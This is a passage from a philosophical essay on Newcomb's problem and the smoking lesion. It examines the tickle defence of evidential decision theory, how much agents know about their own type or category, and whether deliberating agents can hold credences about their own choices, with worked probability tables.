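Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". People decide very quickly that Susan should smoke, and he suspects they just notice that smoking won't give her cancer, and don't consider her craving as evidence. He is probably right about how people reach the verdict, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic, which is all a defender of EDT needs to show that EDT recommends the right choice. Ahmed's comment is a bigger problem for using the case as a test. If Susan can feel the tickle, EDT and CDT agree about what she should do, so her case can't help us choose between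 them.

### Eells's argument

A craving is easy to notice, but a predictor might rely on something that produces no particular sensation. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells developed the defence into a general argument that would cover such cases too. Other two-boxers had concluded that EDT was wrong and had built causal beliefs into the calculation of expected utility. Eells, also a two-boxer, thought this was unnecessary because he believed that EDT recommends two-boxing when an agent applies it properly.

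In his version, the agent's whole set of beliefs and desires takes the place of the craving. The argument has three main premises:

1. The common cause influences the agent's choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
3. She knows that she decides rationally, so that her choice depends only on those beliefs and desires and on her reasoning from them.

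Let C be the common cause, A one of the acts, and B a full description of the agent's relevant beliefs and desires. By the first and third premises, C has no influence on her choice once B is fixed. Two agents with the same B would reason their way to the same act, even if C were present in one and absent in the other. Her act is therefore no further evidence about C:

P(C given A and B) = P(C given not-A and B)

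This equation means that B screens off the act from the common cause. By the second premise, the agent already knows B, so she should use these probabilities when she applies EDT. The equation is defined only while she gives both acts nonzero probability, which she can do until she has worked out what B recommends.

In Newcomb's problem, C is whatever the predictor detected. If the agent's choice doesn't change the probability of C, it doesn't change the probability that the million is there, so EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, as CDT does. If she infers from her beliefs and desires that the predictor probably expected two-boxing, she might put the probability of the million at 0.05. One-boxing is then worth $50,000 to her and two-boxing $51,000.

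Such an agent may accept that the predictor has been right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, but she can't apply these figures to herself. She thinks he is right with probability 0.05 if she takes one box and 0.95 if she takes both. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a predictor with no skill. By Neal's standard, she isn't facing Newcomb's problem, because her self-knowledge has changed her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Eells could accept this and still say EDT gives her the right advice.

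Ahmed applied similar reasoning to the experiment in which Shafir and Tversky told people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. He speculated that the participants thought the program had detected whatever caused their initial inclinations. If so, a participant who felt inclined to take one box would already have the good news and, according to EDT, she should take both. Neal agrees that this would follow, but he sees little reason to think that participants understood the program this way.

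Eells originally assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, as the tainted food does with the two actors' illnesses. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended EDT without this assumption. They describe the remaining assumptions as being about rational deliberation, not causality, so the most natural way to attack the defence is to describe agents who deliberate differently. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the defence to both Jeffrey and Eells and revives it in a version where the agent updates in stages.

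### Agents who do not know their own desires

David Lewis, who helped develop CDT, granted in 1981 that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, the tickle defence might show that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem. But he thought that a decision theory should also guide agents who are only partly rational. Suppose Susan has never recognised her desire for cigarettes and attributes her interest in them to curiosity. Her probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.17, so EDT recommends that she abstain. EDT would recommend smoking if she recognised her desire, yet smoking is no more dangerous for her without that self-knowledge.

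Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter raised a similar objection in 1983. The defence relies on self-knowledge that agents may lack. In the smoking story, people may be unable to detect the state through which the lesion works.

Eells had an answer to part of this. His argument uses beliefs and desires in general, so an agent doesn't have to feel a craving or know that the lesion produces one. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, summarises the requirement as being aware, or "fully-enough aware", of one's beliefs, desires and deliberation. An agent who lacks this awareness at first might gain it by observing her deliberation. For instance, if Susan keeps finding reasons to discount the case against smoking, she may realise that she wants to smoke.

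The answer works best for an agent who calculates expected utilities explicitly, since she has to put some numbers into the formula. It is less convincing for people who decide without calculating, or who calculate with the wrong numbers because they are mistaken about what they want. Eells himself says decision theory applies to the ignorant and inexperienced as much as to the expert. He means ignorance of the world, but it isn't obvious why ignorance of oneself should be treated differently.

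Armendt doubts that either self-knowledge or Eells's premise about how rational agents choose is an obvious principle of practical rationality. If a rational person can misjudge her own desires, EDT and CDT can recommend different acts to her, and the tickle defence shows only that they agree for people with enough self-knowledge. CDT needs no such restriction in the smoking case, because it recommends that Susan smoke if she enjoys it, regardless of what she knows about herself.

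### Choices that go wrong in the execution

Eells's argument concerns what an agent chooses, but EDT ranks what she does, and people sometimes fail to do what they choose. Armendt discusses an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners who think alike face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may choose not to cooperate and then cooperate by mistake, or the reverse. Their slips are correlated, although neither causes the other.

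Suppose that both prisoners' beliefs and desires lead them to choose not to cooperate, but each slips and cooperates 10% of the time. When one slips, the other also slips with probability 0.9. Even a prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires perfectly then learns about his partner's act from his own. The probability that his partner cooperates is 0.9 if he cooperates himself and about 0.01 if he doesn't. EDT therefore ranks cooperating higher if he benefits enough from his partner's cooperation, even though he can't influence it. Slips don't come from beliefs and desires, so knowing these doesn't screen off one act from the other.

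To exclude such cases, Eells needs a further premise about slips. Armendt's version, which he calls symmetric fallibility, requires this equation:

P(does A, chooses not-A, B and C) = P(does not-A, chooses A, B and C)

The same must hold when C is absent. That is, when C and B are both fixed, slips towards an act must be as probable as slips away from it. The prisoners violate this condition. If A is cooperating and C is the partner's cooperation, the left side is 0.09, because both prisoners slip 9% of the time, but the right side is 0, because neither ever chooses to cooperate.

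Eells and Sober argued that an agent should treat the direction of any slip between his decision and his act as random. If he thought his act would be made to fit the correlation regardless of his decision, he would have no reason to apply a theory of rational choice. In less extreme cases, they held, EDT goes wrong only to the extent that the theory of rational choice is inapplicable anyway.

Armendt replies that only an extreme violation of symmetry makes deliberation pointless. Even if the relevance of decision theory came in degrees, EDT would still fail in problems where decision theory is considerably relevant. This seems right, since the prisoner in the example does what he chose nine times out of ten and so has good reason to deliberate. An evidential theorist might do better to rank choices instead of completed acts. Choosing to cooperate tells the prisoner nothing about his partner,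 so this version of EDT would recommend choosing not to cooperate. However, this revises EDT and does not defend the original rule.

### A cause that acts on the decision rule

The first premise, that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires, is the most important for Newcomb's problem. Nozick noticed a related weakness in his own 1969 example of the gene and the scholarly life. If the gene gives its carriers a taste for academic life, preferring that life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it, and the man could learn from his preference that he probably has the gene. Nozick concluded that the example needed a tendency that would show only in a person's parentage or actual decisions.

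A cause that acted on the decision rule would meet this requirement. Nozick allowed for such causes in another of his cases, where two brothers may have inherited a gene that inclines its carriers to take the dominant option.

The smoking lesion can work in the same way. Suppose everyone wants to smoke equally strongly and knows the facts about the lesion. Half the population has the lesion, which inclines people towards CDT. Among carriers, 80% follow CDT and smoke, and 20% follow EDT and abstain. Among people without the lesion, the percentages are reversed. A smoker then has an 80% chance of having the lesion, and an abstainer has a 20% chance. Since everyone has the same beliefs and desires, knowing your own doesn't change these figures. EDT values smoking at −79 and abstaining at −20, so it again disagrees with CDT.

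Eells rejected this possibility. In passages that Neal quotes, Eells argues that once we know a rational agent's probabilities and desires, whether there is a common cause is irrelevant to which act the agent judges correct. The cause can affect a rational person's beliefs and desires "but not the choice of decision rule". This fits his view that rationality is a matter of how acts relate to beliefs and desires. If there is one correct way to relate them, a lesion that made someone relate them differently would make that person irrational.

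Neal objects that the argument requires everyone involved to be perfectly rational. They must all have settled on the correct decision theory without making a mistake, and trying to be rational doesn't guarantee that. Careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be wrong about decision theory, whichever side is right.

Eells needs somewhat less than this. If Susan could be certain that she would follow the correct rule with or without the lesion, she could learn nothing from her act about whether she had the lesion, no matter how many mistakes other people made. But she has no good basis for that certainty. As Neal describes the case, smokers and abstainers all think they are being rational. Susan therefore can't infer which group she belongs to from her confidence in her own reasoning, so she can't use that confidence to screen off her act from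 the lesion.

Ahmed gave a different reason for dismissing lesions that act on the decision rule. If a lesion causes smoking, it should also cause it in people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of cancer. These people would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT, so switching them from one rule to the other would not change whether they smoke. Ahmed concluded that a realistic lesion must cause smoking in some other way, such as by affecting desire.

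This is a good argument about the population Ahmed had in mind, but Neal describes a population to which it doesn't apply. Everyone in it once believed that smoking and cancer were correlated although neither caused the other, but at the time there was no such correlation. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more strongly to avoid cancer. Some people smoked and others abstained. Later research found that smokers did get more cancer, but a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews found that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires about smoking.

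Ahmed's argument starts from people who are unaware of the correlation, so it doesn't apply to this story, where everyone is aware of it. Neal argues that the only explanation left is a common cause that affects both the risk of cancer and the decision rule that people consciously or unconsciously use. He admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more so than the usual one. Ahmed had called this kind of cause absurd, so Neal needs only a coherent example to answer him.

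Neal still thinks that people in this situation should smoke. He compares it to noticing that people you consider rational get cancer more often than those you consider irrational, perhaps because one gene affects both reasoning and health. You would hardly expect to protect yourself by making a decision you thought was irrational. He sees one difference from the ordinary smoking lesion, where a smoker can tell a non-smoker that she gave up a pleasure for nothing and could have done better. When the lesion affects the decision rule, a non-smoker without it could have done better only by an unusual effort of reasoning.

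### From lesions to predictors

Ahmed himself relies on a cause of this kind elsewhere. His discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, Alice and Bob, who share what he calls a "chancy mechanism of deliberation". Alice may know her beliefs and desires when she starts to reason, and her inclinations at every later stage, but she still doesn't know which option her reasoning will lead to, and can find out only by deciding. Because the same process is at work in Bob, she must until then treat either decision as evidence of what he will do, so the tickle defence fails for her.

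Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts this case after rejecting lesions that act on the decision rule. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Neal suggests. The usual lesion has to explain why people smoke in everyday life, where EDT and CDT mostly agree, whereas a shared way of deliberating only has to explain why two people make the same choice in one dilemma where the rules disagree.

Newcomb's predictor resembles the second case. He has to forecast choices between the boxes, which depend on the decision rule, so Ahmed's argument about lesions gives no reason to think that he must work through desires. The usual description of the problem even suggests that he does not, since by stipulation the participants want as much money as possible and believe that the predictor is accurate. If this is true of all of them, then, as Neal points out, they can choose differently only because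 they follow different rules or apply the same rule with different success. A predictor who is right about both one-boxers and two-boxers must have found some sign of these differences, whether or not he knows what it is a sign of.

Real participants are less uniform. Some might dislike looking greedy, and others might doubt the predictor's record. A predictor who detected these attitudes would be basing his forecasts on beliefs and desires, as Eells assumed, and a participant who knew her own attitudes could often work out what he had probably forecast. So the tickle defence applies to only some possible predictors, and you can't tell from a record of correct forecasts whether it applies to the one you are facing.

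The defence could be extended if agents also knew their own decision rules. In the example where the lesion inclines people towards CDT, someone who knows that she follows EDT has a 20% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, smoking then has a value of −19 and abstaining a value of −20, so EDT recommends smoking. But EDT followers in the example abstain, which is part of what links smoking to the lesion. If they all knew their rule and took account of it, they would smoke too, and smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion. The example therefore works only if most people don't know which rule they follow, or don't use that knowledge as evidence about whether they have the lesion.

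### Rationality as the common cause

The Lithuanian sociologist Zenonas Norkus thought that discussions of Newcomb's problem had neglected how best to explain the predictor's success. He proposed that the predictor need only be able to tell whether an agent is "bright", meaning prone to choose the dominant option in problems of this kind. Norkus considered everyone else stupid or only boundedly rational, including people who apply EDT in the straightforward way. On his account, a bright agent's rationality is the common cause of her choice to take both boxes and the predictor's earlier decision to leave the closed box empty.

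Suppose bright agents always take both boxes, the others always take one, and the predictor identifies members of each group correctly 90% of the time. His accuracy is then 0.9 for both choices, as in the standard problem. A bright agent who knows she is bright gives the million a probability of 0.1. Her expected payoff is $100,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so she takes both, though she will probably leave with only $1,000. Most of the people who take one box leave with a million. Switching to one box at the last minute wouldn't improve her chance of getting the million, because the predictor has already responded to what kind of agent she is.

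This gives two-boxers an answer to the challenge "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Norkus says the challenge is persuasive because we find it hard to believe that rationality could doom people to constant failure, or that irrationality could guarantee success. They usually don't, but he considers Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma situations where being rational is an affliction. Gibbard and Harper similarly said in 1978 that irrational people will do well if a predictor rewards predicted irrationality.

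The proposal explains how two-boxers could be both rational and poor, but it can't show that they are rational, because it assumes they are. A one-boxer could tell the same story with the labels exchanged, so that the predictor recognises rational people, who take one box, and rewards them for it. The forecasts, choices and payments would be the same in both versions. The predictor only has to distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers, and he needs no opinion about which group is rational.

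A successful predictor also doesn't have to detect rationality under either description, as Neal's category predictor shows. Norkus said only that his assumption is sufficient to explain the predictor's success. The assumption is probably too simple as an account of what real predictors would detect.

His refusal to infer rationality from wealth is better supported. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any pair of decision theories, there are cases in which followers of one do better on average than followers of the other. He describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. A cruder example is a predictor who ignores what people will choose and gives a million to everyone he identifies as a follower of CDT. Followers of EDT would get less, however well they reasoned about the boxes.

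## How much an agent must know about its own type

If a predictor bases his forecast on an agent's type, an agent certain of its own type would know the forecast and, following EDT, would take both boxes. Most people are less certain of their type. A simple model shows how certain they would have to be for EDT to favor taking both boxes.

### When 99% is not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that there are two types of agent. The one-boxing type takes one box 95% of the time, and the two-boxing type takes both boxes 95% of the time. The predictor always identifies an agent's type but cannot foresee when an agent will act against it. He puts the million in the closed box only for agents of the one-boxing type. If the types are equally common, he is right about 95% of the agents who take one box and 95% of those who take both.

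Now take an agent that is 99% sure it is the two-boxing type. Out of 10,000 agents in its position, 100 would be the one-boxing type:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing type (closed box full) | 95 | 5 |
| Two-boxing type (closed box empty) | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 590 agents who take one box, 95 (16%) find the million. Of the 9,410 who take both, five (0.05%) find it. EDT therefore values one-boxing at about $161,000 and two-boxing at about $1,500. It recommends taking one box, even though the agent would then probably leave with nothing.

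This agent doesn't meet Neal's condition that nothing an agent knows about itself should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy. It thinks the predictor will be right with probability 0.16 if it takes one box and 0.9995 if it takes both. EDT still favours one-boxing, because the two probabilities add up to 1.16, well above the threshold of 1.001. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree even when the condition fails badly.

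To find where EDT switches, let d be the agent's probability that it is the one-boxing type. The sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the prize, so EDT recommends one box as long as taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001:

0.95d ÷ (0.95d + 0.05(1 − d)) − 0.05d ÷ (0.05d + 0.95(1 − d)) > 0.001

When d is very small, the first fraction is about 19d and the second about d ÷ 19. The difference is about 18.95d, which exceeds 0.001 only if d is greater than about 0.00005. EDT switches to two-boxing when the agent's doubt about being the two-boxing type falls below roughly 0.005%, or one in 19,000. The same threshold applies to an agent nearly certain it is the one-boxing type.

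The threshold depends mainly on the prize. If the prize were $10,000 instead of $1 million, a doubt of just under 0.6% would be small enough. Whether the predictor is perfect matters much less. If he misread one agent in ten, the threshold would rise only to about 0.007%. The tickle defence would therefore require an agent in this model to know itself far better than most people know themselves.

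### Learning your type from your own record

An agent could reduce its doubt by looking at its past choices. Ordinary choices won't help if both types make them in the same way, but past choices between the boxes will. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and remembers which boxes it took each time, but never learned what was in the closed one. (In this model, a single look inside would have revealed its type.) Each type makes its usual choice with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, so every past choice multiplies the odds by 19 in favor of the type that usually makes that choice.

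| Past choices | Odds on the likelier type | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| Both boxes, once | 19 to 1 | $500,000 | $3,762 |
| Both boxes, twice | 361 to 1 | $50,000 | $1,146 |
| Both boxes, three times | 6,859 to 1 | $2,762 | $1,008 |
| Both boxes, four times | 130,321 to 1 | $146 | $1,000 |
| One box, three times | 6,859 to 1 | $999,992 | $998,238 |
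| One box, four times | 130,321 to 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,854 |

After three two-box choices in a row, the agent's doubt about its own type is still 0.015%, and EDT recommends taking one box. A fourth lowers the doubt to 0.0008%, which is low enough for EDT to recommend taking both.

Four one-box choices also make EDT recommend taking both boxes. The agent is now so sure it is the one-boxing type that it regards the million as practically guaranteed whatever it does, so it should take the extra $1,000 too. But that reasoning assumes that an agent with its record takes one box 95% of the time, yet it leads the agent to take both.

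An agent that followed EDT without slips from the beginning would take one box four times and both boxes the fifth time. That choice would bring its odds back down to 6,859 to 1, so it would take one box the sixth time, both the seventh, and so on. In the long run it would take one box about half the time, which fits neither type, so it would eventually have to give up the model. But an agent that has taken both boxes four times, perhaps before it adopted EDT, will keep taking both and become surer of its type each time.

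### Slips that repeat and agents that change

The factor of 19 assumes that slips are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of each type have permanently misunderstood the rules and so behave like the other type. An agent then can't be more than 99% sure of its type, however often it has taken both boxes, because it might be a confused agent of the one-boxing type. In the original model, a 1% doubt was more than enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but here EDT still switches to two-boxing after four two-box choices. A confused one-boxing type and an ordinary two-boxing type would each take one box now with probability 0.05, so taking one box would not help to tell them apart. The agent therefore assigns a probability of about 1% to the million being there, whichever option it takes. What EDT recommends depends on whether the present choice would still be evidence about the agent's type,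 and it may not be even when the agent is unsure of its type.

The model also assumes that the agent reasoned in the past as it does now. Suppose the agent has studied decision theory since its last choice and thinks there is a 1% chance that this changed its type. If the predictor reads its present type, the agent can be only about 99% sure of that type, however long its record of two-boxing. In this case its choice is further evidence about its type, as it was for the 10,000 agents above, so EDT recommends taking one box.

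An agent that studies its past choices has already changed in one respect, since it had none to study when it first chose. Wells avoids this complication in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* by stipulating that his agents, who face the boxes every month, believe each time that the decision is a one-off and have forgotten their earlier choices and winnings.

### Knowing your category

A person might also learn about herself from the predictor's method. Neal works out what participants can know about a predictor who sorts people into categories and predicts that a fixed proportion of each category will one-box.

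If an agent knows her category and the proportion of its members predicted to one-box, her choice is no longer evidence about what was predicted for her. In Neal's main example, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9% of category 1. A member who knows this assigns a probability of 0.139 to the million being in the box, whatever she chooses, so EDT values one-boxing at $139,000 and two-boxing at $140,000.

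If you don't know your category, your choice is still evidence about the prediction, even if you know everything else about the predictor's method. In the same example, 73% of one-boxers belong to category 2, where the predictor always forecasts one-boxing, and 27% belong to category 1. If you take one box, the probability of the million is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.139, or about 0.77. If you take both, you are probably in category 1, and the same calculation gives 0.23. For either choice, the predictor is right about 77% of the time, which is its overall accuracy. Neal notes that people can hardly fail to know their age or height but may well not know their brain volume or which variants of a gene they carry.

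In Wells's "Bluecomb", an observer fills the closed box for people he judges to have blue eyes. Even if blue-eyed people tend to take one box, a woman who knows her eye colour learns nothing from her choice about whether the box is full, so EDT recommends taking both. If the predictor instead scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, she probably doesn't know whether she has it, and EDT recommends taking only the closed box. CDT recommends taking both boxes in either case.

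### Knowing your category but not the policy

Between these extremes, you might know your category but not how its members choose or what the predictor forecasts for them. Neal models this by treating all one-boxing rates as equally likely at first, then ruling out those that would make the predictor's stated accuracy impossible. He also considers participants who know something about themselves that the predictor does not, such as whether they have read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while deliberating. When the stated accuracy is 0.7, participants should hold these estimates of the predictor's accuracy about themselves:

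| What you know about yourself | Member of the larger group | Member of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Your category, with two equal categories | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Your category, with an 80:20 split | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Your category, with a 95:5 split | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A private fact that splits people 60:40 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| A private fact that splits people 80:20 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The last two rows assume that the predictor's own categories are equal in size. Knowing which category you belong to is then useless, because nothing distinguishes it from the other. The same is true if you don't know which category is larger and have no reason to favour either. When the categories are unequal, the predictor's overall accuracy depends mostly on the larger one, so it is weaker evidence of his skill with the smaller.

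Every estimate in the table is above 0.5005, so EDT recommends one box even to someone whose private fact puts her in a 20% minority. For the estimate of 0.56, the expected value under EDT is about $562,000 for one-boxing and $439,000 for two-boxing.

Beliefs about how people like you choose can have a larger effect. In one of Neal's examples, a participant from a 20% category expects two-boxing to be more common in both categories, especially the larger one. She should think the predictor is right with probability 0.77 if she takes one box but only 0.29 if she takes both. These probabilities sum to 1.06, so EDT narrowly favours one box, with an expected payoff of $769,000 compared with $714,000 for both. These results depend on the starting beliefs, and Neal acknowledges that real participants know far more about themselves than one private fact.

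### Whether to find out

Learning her own type can be bad news for an agent who follows EDT. In Wells's "Viewcomb", she can look inside the closed box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that a predictor who is right 90% of the time has probably foreseen this. Her expected payoff from looking is therefore $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only the closed box, with an expected payoff of $900,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

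The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor who relies on a gene that inclines people towards taking one box or both. A genetic test would tell you which variant you have and so what is in the box. Pollock argued that you should take both boxes after either result, so you should also take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it. As Neal reports, Ahmed replied that choosing before the test and choosing after it are different problems. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so different choices may be rational.

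Neal adds that the chance to take the test must be rare and come only after the forecast, or the predictor's data would no longer apply. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and only people who would otherwise take one box are willing to pay for the test. Willingness to pay is then as good a sign of the million as one-boxing. Under EDT, paying $500 and taking both boxes is worth $900,500, or $500 more than just taking one box. So a follower of EDT would pay up to $1,000 to learn her type if the predictor had not allowed for the test, but up to $799,000 to avoid looking in the box if he had allowed for her looking.

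Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it means the agent pays for a test even though she will take both boxes whatever the result. Neal considers paying for such a test clearly irrational in the comparable smoking case, where a lesion affects people's decision rule.

### A student who answers one question

Sometimes a participant can work out the forecast without a test. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) describes a game show whose predictor, Cassandra, interviews the contestants beforehand and is right 99% of the time. A single parent of three takes one box and wins the million, while a philosophy student's classmates in the audience scoff at the choice. The student then tells the host that Cassandra asked her only one question, whether she studied philosophy. She takes both boxes, finds the closed one empty, and says as she leaves that she would have got nothing if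 she hadn't taken both.

Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing, and Neal reads the story as a joke mocking two-boxers. He points out that the student is right, because she knows that Cassandra's forecast depends only on her answer, and she has learned from her classmates' scoffing how philosophy students choose. She can therefore infer before she decides that the box is empty, much as if she could see inside it. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take the $1,000.

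Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just begun her degree after a career in military intelligence, that she doesn't know what other philosophy students think about the boxes, and that her classmates keep quiet. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of how the others choose, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But she may think her career makes her atypical. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers, since there are so few of them.

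The story also fits poorly with the argument it introduces. Viger and colleagues argue that a person's psychology leaves "telltale signs" of her eventual choice, which the predictor can detect even if she cannot. They consider a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that Cassandra must be convinced too, and then takes both. They reply that Cassandra would have foreseen the change of heart, and that the choice reveals the player's nature, "possibly even to herself". The agent that took one box four times and then took both boxes reasoned much like this player. It gained the extra $1,000 only because its predictor identified its type instead of predicting its choice. But a Cassandra who asked a single question could not have detected a change of heart either. She would have left the box empty for every student who gave the same answer, including one who was about to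 take one box.

### Claiming to be an exception

The former intelligence officer doubts that the predictor's record applies to her. Neal observes that such doubts are easier to believe when the predictor is right 90% of the time than when he is right 99.99% of the time. Suppose he is wrong only about members of one unusual group, for whom he does no better than a coin flip. If his overall accuracy is 90%, that group could include one participant in five, but if it is 99.99%, the group could include only one in 5,000.

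Even if such a group exists, you need a reason to think that you belong to it. Neal suggests, for example, that you may have grown up with fringe religious beliefs that you think shaped your reasoning, or that you may have just thought of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes. But nearly everyone is unusual in some way, including the past participants whom the predictor got right, and some of them probably thought of clever arguments too. A predictor can also make such doubts harder to justify by hiding his categories, or by using narrow ones in which your unusual trait may be common.

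Ahmed answers that anyone facing Newcomb's problem has "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him now" from everyone else who ever faces it. This works better as a condition on the problem, much like Neal's, than as a description of people, since everyone has private knowledge and some of it may well be relevant. If it is a condition, someone who does have such evidence faces a different problem, and her case doesn't count against what EDT recommends in Newcomb's.

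EDT's recommendation also changes only if you are very confident that you are an exception. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate with ordinary people and 50% accurate with exceptions, and that your choice gives no evidence about which you are. If you are 99% sure that you are an exception, the probability that he predicts your choice correctly is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.504, so EDT still recommends taking one box. It recommends taking both only if you are more than 99.87% sure.

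Such confidence is especially hard to justify in Nozick's original version, because the predictor has often been right about your own choices. If he had correctly forecast 20 of them in a row, each between two options, the odds that you are an exception would fall by a factor of 1.8^20, or about 127,000. But this calculation assumes his skill carries over from your everyday choices to the boxes.

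In some cases a participant is clearly an exception. Viger and colleagues imagine that a contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed takes her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, since the forecast has nothing to do with the friend.

### Which record applies

The dispute about exceptions is partly about which group of past choices you should compare yours with. Frank Arntzenius devised a case where the choice of group matters. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A winning bet on the Yankees pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Either way, you do $1 better by betting on the Red Sox, so EDT always bets on them. Its followers lose an average of 70 cents a game, while followers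 of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that this comparison averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, explains Ahmed's view that you should compare yourself only with people who had the same information when they chose. Among bettors who have heard that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do better. Among people in front of Newcomb's boxes, who don't know what is in the closed one, those who take one box do better.

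Schwarz would instead compare people who face the same facts outside their control, including the contents of the closed box. Two-boxers then come out $1,000 ahead. He admits he can't defend this choice of population without assuming what is in dispute, but thinks the same is true of Ahmed's. On Schwarz's view, a participant can take both boxes while accepting that she is entirely typical and that the closed box is therefore probably empty.

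## Whether an agent can predict its own choice while deliberating

In the two-type model, an agent that is 99% sure it is the two-boxing type can work out how likely it is to take one box. The one-boxing type takes one box with probability 0.95 and the two-boxing type with probability 0.05, so the agent's probability of taking one box is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%. This is an option-credence, the probability an agent gives, while deliberating, to choosing a particular option. Some philosophers think a rational agent cannot have one.

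Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends the view stated in its title. In its strong form, the thesis is that while you deliberate, you cannot rationally hold any credence about which option you will choose. The weak form excludes only certainty. Some defenders also argue that such credences have no use in choosing. These claims apply only to your own predictions about the choice you are making now. Other people may predict that choice, and you may predict what you will choose next year.

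### What the thesis would exclude

If you can't have option-credences, you can't have probabilities for many other things either. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, pointed out that this applies to any event whose probability depends on your act. Suppose you think the million is there with probability 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. If you also give the million an overall probability of 0.3, your probability q of one-boxing has to satisfy this equation:

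0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.3

So q is 0.25. Without an option-credence, you can't have an overall probability for the million, which is the p in CDT's formula. A follower of CDT doesn't need p in Newcomb's problem, but does in problems where the best act depends on it.

EDT needs only the conditional probabilities of the million, which are 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. However, the probability of the million given one-boxing is usually defined as the probability of both together divided by the probability of one-boxing. That divisor is an option-credence, the agent's credence that it will choose a given option. Rabinowicz replies in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that an agent may have the conditional probabilities without having option-credences.

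Levi goes further and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the description of the predictor to specify the probability of each choice given the forecast, but EDT needs the probability of each forecast given the choice. Converting one to the other requires overall probabilities for the forecasts, and together these imply credences about which option the agent will choose. Neal's version avoids this objection because it specifies from the start how accurate the predictor is given each choice.

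### Betting on your own act

Spohn's simplest argument is that option-credences have no role in a decision. You consider what each act would lead to and how much you would like the results, and then choose the act whose results you like best, however likely you were to do it. He admits that people say things like "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." He thinks this expresses a belief about circumstances, namely that there probably won't be a heatwave, a change of fashion or a cash offer that would make shorts the best choice. The remark is out of place once you have to decide whether to put them on.

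His other argument is about betting. Decision theorists often measure a person's credence by the bets she accepts. If you would pay at most $90 for a ticket that pays $200 if it rains, your credence in rain is 90 ÷ 200, or 0.45. Rabinowicz reconstructs the problem that arises when you bet on your own act.

Suppose Dora is choosing between a film, which is worth $10 to her, and a concert, which is worth $14. Someone offers her a bet that she will go to the film. She can win it simply by going, so she adds the net gain to the value of the film and compares the total with the concert:

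| Bet on the film | Price as a share of the prize | Net gain if she goes | Film plus net gain | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $10, pays $15 | 67% | $5 | $15 | Takes the bet and sees the film |
| Costs $4, pays $6 | 67% | $2 | $12 | Refuses and goes to the concert |
| Costs $95, pays $100 | 95% | $5 | $15 | Takes the bet and sees the film |

Dora accepts one of the first two bets and refuses the other, although their odds are the same, and she accepts the third at much worse odds. So her credence doesn't set a limit on the odds she will accept. Her choices depend only on the net gain, so the odds she accepts are not evidence of how likely she thought she was to see the film.

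### Levi's argument and his complaint

Levi uses bets on the option that the agent already prefers. Suppose Dora prefers to go to a concert and can buy a bet that pays $100 if she goes. She would pay any price up to $100, because she will at least get her money back by going. Her betting rate, the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, is 1. If this rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will go.

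Levi also holds that an act is not available to someone who is certain she won't do it. If she is certain she won't choose the film, it is no longer an option, and the rule "choose the best option" has nothing to exclude. The same would be true of every decision, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by rejecting option-credences.

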